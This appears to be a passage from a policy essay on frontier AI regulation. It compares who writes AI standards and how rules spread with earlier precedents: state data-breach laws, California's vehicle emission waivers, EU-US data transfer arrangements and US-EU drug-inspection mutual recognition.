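The Commission's 2023 request for European standards covered high-risk uses such as hiring software, but not the duties of frontier developers. The standards ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let some drafts skip a final vote to save time. The lack of standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's high-risk duties. The EU postponed them in July 2026.

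CAISI can work faster than an international committee because it does not need dozens of national bodies to agree. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, and CAISI's future is uncertain enough that OpenAI has asked Congress to make it permanent. The federal government was also developing tests of advanced models' cyber abilities, which it aimed to finish by early August 2026. Lehane says OpenAI is one of the companies helping to shape these tests.

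Federal guidance can also change when a new administration takes office. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A state that automatically accepts the latest version of the framework would accept such changes too.

### Who writes standards, who pays and who is absent

Countries vote at ISO through their national standards bodies, and the experts who write the drafts usually depend on their employers to give them time and pay for their travel. A company with offices in several countries can have employees in several delegations. ISO sells its standards, which helps pay for the system but makes it harder for the public to read them.

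The European bodies have a similar structure. The EU helps fund groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and these groups can comment on drafts but cannot vote on them. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the European AI committee's members came from companies or consultancies. This shows that companies and consultancies could afford to take part, but it does not prove that companies controlled the drafts.

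Frontier developers can take part in several standards and industry bodies at once. Anthropic lists work with NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, seats on two steering committees of the Coalition for Secure AI, and founding membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Only companies can join the forum, and they fund its work. The other founders were Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum already has some influence, since Google DeepMind cites its reports in its own framework and OpenAI uses the forum's feedback when assessing risk.

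Rowan, the invented country with no frontier developer, could join ISO and vote, but it would have to find and pay experts and keep sending them to meetings for years. People a model might harm have even less chance of taking part, because few belong to an organisation that follows AI standards.

### Which questions experts should settle

There are practical reasons to leave the details to experts. The American and Singaporean institutes got different scores for the same model, which showed that small software settings can change a result. Legislators cannot write those settings into a statute and revise them every few months. Developers' staff know the models best, and a committee that excluded them might choose tests that nobody could run.

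A technical document becomes a problem when it also sets how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a standard requires a trial with 200 beginners to test whether a model helps them carry out a step in making a biological weapon, and classes the model as safe if their success rate rises by less than 20 percentage points. Experts should decide how many people the trial needs and how to measure success. But whether society should tolerate an increase of 19 points is a political question, and companies that profit from releasing the model should not settle it.

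Supporters of expert-led standards can reply that governments keep the final decision, since a standard has no legal force until a law or an official gives it that force. This reply is good in the EU, where the Commission can reject or replace a standard, but weaker in the three states, where developers and auditors can choose standards without official approval.

Legislatures could reduce the problem by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves, or by giving that decision to an official who must explain it in public. They could also require the standards to be free for anyone to read. The EU's Court of Justice moved in this direction in March 2024, when it ruled that the Commission had to release harmonised standards requested by two non-profit groups because the standards formed part of EU law.

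Funding is a harder problem, because somebody has to pay the experts. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund for independent evaluators, so that none of them depends on a single developer. Governments could apply the same idea to standards committees. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose which consumer groups, academics and smaller countries received the money.

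## Earlier cases of copied and mutually recognised rules

Frontier AI laws are too new to show which ways of making rules compatible will last, but governments have longer experience in other fields. Other American states copied California's law on data breaches and adopted its limits on car exhaust. The EU has decided three times that American protection of personal data is adequate, and the two sides now rely on each other's inspections of drug factories.

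### Data-breach notification: one idea in 50 state laws

California was the first state to make organisations tell people when someone had taken their personal data. The governor signed the law on 25 September 2002 and it took effect the following July, according to the 2014 version of Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart*. The law covers any business that operates in California and stores such data on computers, even if its headquarters are elsewhere.

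No other state followed until 2005, when a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold information about consumers, affected 163,000 people. ChoicePoint at first warned only Californians, because only California required a warning. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach* (2015) reports that 22 states passed notification laws in 2005. By October 2006, 36 states had them, and most of the new laws followed California's model, according to *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*. South Dakota and Alabama were the last to pass one, in 2018.

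The copied laws diverged over time. California amended its own law in 2011, 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2019, and each time the other states had to decide whether to follow. *Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (2020), a law review article on all 50 statutes, finds that they look alike but have small differences that add up. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification in the United States and Territories* (2021) compares the laws on 17 provisions, including their definitions of a breach and of personal information.

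Suppose an intruder opens a retailer's customer file but does not copy it. California's breach-notification law covers unauthorised "acquisition" of data, while New York's has also covered unauthorised access since 2019. The retailer might therefore have to warn its customers in New York but not those in California. It would also have to check the law of every other state where it had customers.

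Federal rules cover some industries, such as health care and banking, but Congress has never passed a general breach-notification law. Saniuk-Heinig, Forbes and Scanlon, writing for the privacy association IAPP, conclude that the state and territorial laws amount to a nationwide mandate, though differences between them complicate compliance. California's 2002 law still shapes that mandate, which supports Bommasani and colleagues' view that early policy choices can have lasting effects.

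States have less reason to copy a frontier AI law than a breach law. A breach law gives a state's residents a new right to be warned, but anyone can already read a framework that a developer has published for California. Legislators in 2005 could also copy a law that plainly covered the breach in the news, while SB 53 may not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

Small differences between frontier laws should also do less harm than small differences between data breach laws, because the heaviest frontier duties fall on a few companies that can afford lawyers, while breach laws apply to businesses of every size.

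### Vehicle emissions: two standards and no third

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. Congress made an exception for California, which had standards before the federal government did. The exception works in three steps:

1. California writes a standard and determines that its rules are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones.
2. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for California unless the evidence supports one of three grounds for refusal.
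3. Other states may then adopt California's standard, but only in identical form and at least two years before the model year it covers.

Carmakers therefore never face more than two sets of rules. They can build "federal cars" or "California cars", according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. The EPA has granted California more than 50 waivers since the 1960s.

Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential* counts 19 adopters, including the District of Columbia. States using California's rules accounted for 40 per cent of new car sales in 2022.

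If Congress had designed frontier AI regulation this way, New York could have chosen between SB 53 and a federal rule but could not have set a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois could not have required audits. Requiring identical text prevents the gradual divergence between states that complicates breach laws, but it allows only California to improve on the federal standard.

In May 2025, Congress voted to cancel three of the waivers, including the one behind California's plan to phase out petrol cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent federal regulation by simple majority. Congress had never used the act against a waiver before, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June.

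Both the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the act did not apply to waivers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explain that the EPA had always treated a waiver as a decision on one application, not a regulation. California and ten states that had adopted identical rules sued on the day Trump signed, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

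The EPA sent Congress four more California vehicle emission waivers in June 2026, one of them from 2009 (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*). On 2 September, a federal judge ordered the agency to restore the waivers' earlier legal status while California's lawsuit continued. Senior Republican senators have asked an appeals court to overturn that ruling, but the Senate has effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

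States that adopt California's standards depend on its waivers, so cancelling one waiver undermines the matching rules in every other state. Alabama's breach law, by contrast, would survive if California repealed its own. But the exception has also preserved some regulation, because California's earlier standards remain in force even though the EPA repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. According to Grist, California's standards are the country's most important government policy on vehicle emissions.

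Car emissions rules differ from frontier AI rules mainly because officials can measure a car's exhaust and compare it with a legal limit before the car goes on sale, while SB 53 sets no limit for a model to meet. California also needs federal permission to regulate car emissions but not AI developers. It would need permission for AI only if Congress overrode the frontier laws and let states apply for exemptions.

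### EU decisions on American data protection

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate, and companies may then send data there without extra safeguards. The EU's highest court has ruled that adequate protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The Commission negotiates with the other government but makes the decision alone.

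The court struck down the first arrangement with the United States, Safe Harbor, in 2015, after 15 years, and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020, after four. Both times it objected that American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge this.

Companies could therefore lose the arrangement even if they kept every promise. In 2020 the court refused a transition period, so companies had to switch immediately to alternatives such as standard contracts, which *Third Time’s the Charm* (Satish, 2026) describes as more costly and less flexible.

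The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. An American executive order limits surveillance, and a new Data Protection Review Court hears Europeans' complaints. A lower EU court upheld the Commission's decision in September 2025 (Satish gives the year as 2024), as Wery (2025) explains in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. Philippe Latombe, the French legislator who brought the case, has appealed.

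By 19 November 2026, the highest court had not ruled and more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the Data Privacy Framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

Some of the American institutions behind the framework have weakened. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three of the five members of the board that reviews how the complaints system works, leaving it without a quorum. The Supreme Court later upheld the president's dismissal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises under the framework. The EU's decision refers to the FTC's independence.

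Privacy advocates also object that the surveillance limits rest on an executive order rather than legislation (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*). A later president could revoke the order without Congress's approval.

Max Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier arrangements, was drafting a third challenge in August. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by his group noyb, argues that the FTC ruling has major implications. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, sees no practical effect, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. He may be right about daily enforcement, but the two earlier judgments depended on what American law guaranteed, and his answer does not settle that question.

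People in the EU have a fundamental right to data protection and can defend it in court. Nobody has a comparable right to a particular safety assessment of an AI model, so an EU decision to accept SB 53 reports would probably attract fewer lawsuits. It would still depend on American laws that the Commission could not control.

### Drug-factory inspections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European inspectors both check whether drug factories follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules for making medicines of consistent quality. The two sides agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections but never fully carried out the plan. A revised version took effect on 1 November 2017, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

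The FDA assessed each EU country separately, because countries apply EU law in their own ways. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) sets out the process:

1. FDA staff watched EU officials audit the country's inspectors against 78 indicators. The audits included visits to factories.
2. The FDA then reviewed the country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records, procedures and a sample of inspection reports.
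3. It decided whether the inspectors were "capable". They did not have to use the same procedures as the FDA.

The EU completed its assessment of the FDA in mid-2017. The FDA started observing audits in 2014 and recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* puts the work at five years. A deadline may have helped, since according to RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact*, the agreement could have ended if the FDA had not finished by 15 July 2019, though an extension was possible.

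Inspection reports contain trade secrets, so the two sides also needed legal power to exchange them. Congress had given the FDA that power in 2012, provided the agency first certified that the foreign government could protect the information and obtained its written promise of confidentiality. California's officials have no comparable power to send confidential AI incident reports abroad.

In 2019, the FDA avoided 25 per cent of its routine EU inspections by relying on its partners' reports, according to *MRA*, an industry news item that quotes the agency. Later figures also include agreements with other countries. RAPS's *FDA's drug quality report* gives 190 inspections under such agreements in fiscal year 2023 and 198 in 2024. It gives 44 for 2022, but another industry article, *Despite MRA*, gives 144, so it is unclear how sharply the number rose in 2023.

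Since July 2019, the EU has also let importers of American medicines for human use skip quality tests on each batch if the manufacturer has already carried them out in the United States. It extended this to veterinary medicines in May 2026.

The agreement still lets either side inspect any factory or reject a particular report, for example if it contains inconsistencies. In practice, it still does not cover vaccines or plasma products, and *Despite MRA* reports that the two sides paused work on pre-approval inspections.

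FDA and EU inspectors apply essentially the same quality standards, but frontier AI has no such agreed standard. California and New York also have no official inspectors for another government to assess. If New York's DIGIT wanted to rely on Illinois's audits from 2028, it could watch auditors at work and review their reports, as the FDA did, but it would be assessing private firms rather than state officials.

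With only a few firms to assess, DIGIT might need months instead of five years. Deciding what a good audit looks like would be harder, since nobody has written an equivalent of the 78 indicators.

### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Rules can also spread without any government copying or recognising them. Many carmakers build all their vehicles to California's standards because making different cars for different states would cost more. The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the way a large, strict market can raise standards elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide.

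Bradford identified five conditions for the Brussels effect. A published safety framework meets most of them better than a limit on releasing a model does.

| Condition | Published framework | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|
| The market is too large to abandon | Met, since publishing costs far less than leaving | Weaker, since a company can stay in the market but launch one model later |
| The regulator can enforce the rule | Easy to check that the document exists | Officials must be able to judge a model's risks |
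| The rule is stricter than others | New York's demand for detail sets the pace among the states | The EU's requirement of acceptable risk sets the pace |
| Companies cannot escape by moving | Mostly met, if the duty applies wherever a company offers its models | Mostly met, for the same reason |
| One version for all markets is cheaper | Met, since one document can serve everywhere | Often not met, since a company can block users by location |

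The last condition explains most of the difference. Larch, the invented frontier developer, would save money by using one framework everywhere.

Suppose Larch expects a new model to earn $400 million a month, including $80 million from the EU, and the EU's risk assessment delays the launch by three months. Larch loses about $240 million in sales if it waits only in the EU, and $1.2 billion if it waits everywhere. Unless it shares the EU's concern about the model, it has a strong reason to launch elsewhere first.

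The EU code would allow this, because its release limit covers only the EU market (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). Companies have already treated Europe separately for other reasons. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

A limit on release could still spread in some cases:

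- **Open models.** If Larch publishes a model's weights, people in Europe can obtain copies from elsewhere. A licence that excludes Europeans would be hard to enforce, so Larch might have to delay publication worldwide to keep the model out of the EU.
- **Shared safeguards.** If Larch adds safeguards to satisfy the EU, using them everywhere may cost little. But if they also block harmless requests, Larch may switch them off in other markets.
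- **Promises in a framework.** California could try to enforce a general promise about release in Larch's framework, even one that Larch wrote for the EU. Larch could avoid this by limiting the promise to Europe.

A framework can therefore carry a release limit from one jurisdiction to another, but only if the company writes the limit in general terms, as OpenAI has done.

### Conditions for lasting recognition

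Four precedents from different fields cannot prove which conditions matter most, but comparing drug inspections with data transfers is still useful. The same two governments reached a fairly stable arrangement on inspections, while a court rejected two of their arrangements on data transfers.

The drug agreement shows how governments can build trust in each other's inspectors. The revised version let the FDA recognise countries one at a time, after watching their inspectors being audited. Exchanging laws and written procedures would have been faster, but would not have shown whether inspectors noticed problems in a factory. A government that trusts another country's inspectors can also accept an unwelcome finding without repeating the inspection.

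Enforcement has to be comparable but need not be identical. An EU statement of non-compliance keeps a factory's products off the market, while an FDA warning letter is only advisory. The agreement still works because each side can act on the other's findings itself. Under the Data Privacy Framework, Europeans rely more heavily on American bodies to enforce the rules, so doubts about the FTC's independence threaten the whole arrangement.

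Arrangements also last longer when the laws behind them are hard to change. An act of Congress authorises the exchange of drug inspection reports, whereas the surveillance limits in the data framework come from an executive order. But even arrangements based on a statute can be undone. California's waivers had a statutory basis for more than 50 years before Congress cancelled three of them by simple majority. State breach laws are the least exposed to decisions elsewhere because each state has its own statute, which is also why the laws differ so much.

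A lasting arrangement also needs a way to handle changes. The drug agreement has a joint committee that can add new products, and the FDA and the EU can reject a single report without ending the arrangement. Under the Clean Air Act, states must give carmakers two years' notice before applying a new California standard. States that copied California's breach law made no similar plan for changes, so their laws diverged.

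Recognition under the data arrangements could only succeed or fail as a whole, so when the court struck down Privacy Shield, every participating company lost its protection on the same day. California's equivalence clause has a similar weakness, because it sets no transition period if the state stops accepting a federal rule. A safer recognition agreement for frontier AI could begin with one duty and a few auditors, and let regulators suspend one auditor without cancelling everyone else's approval.
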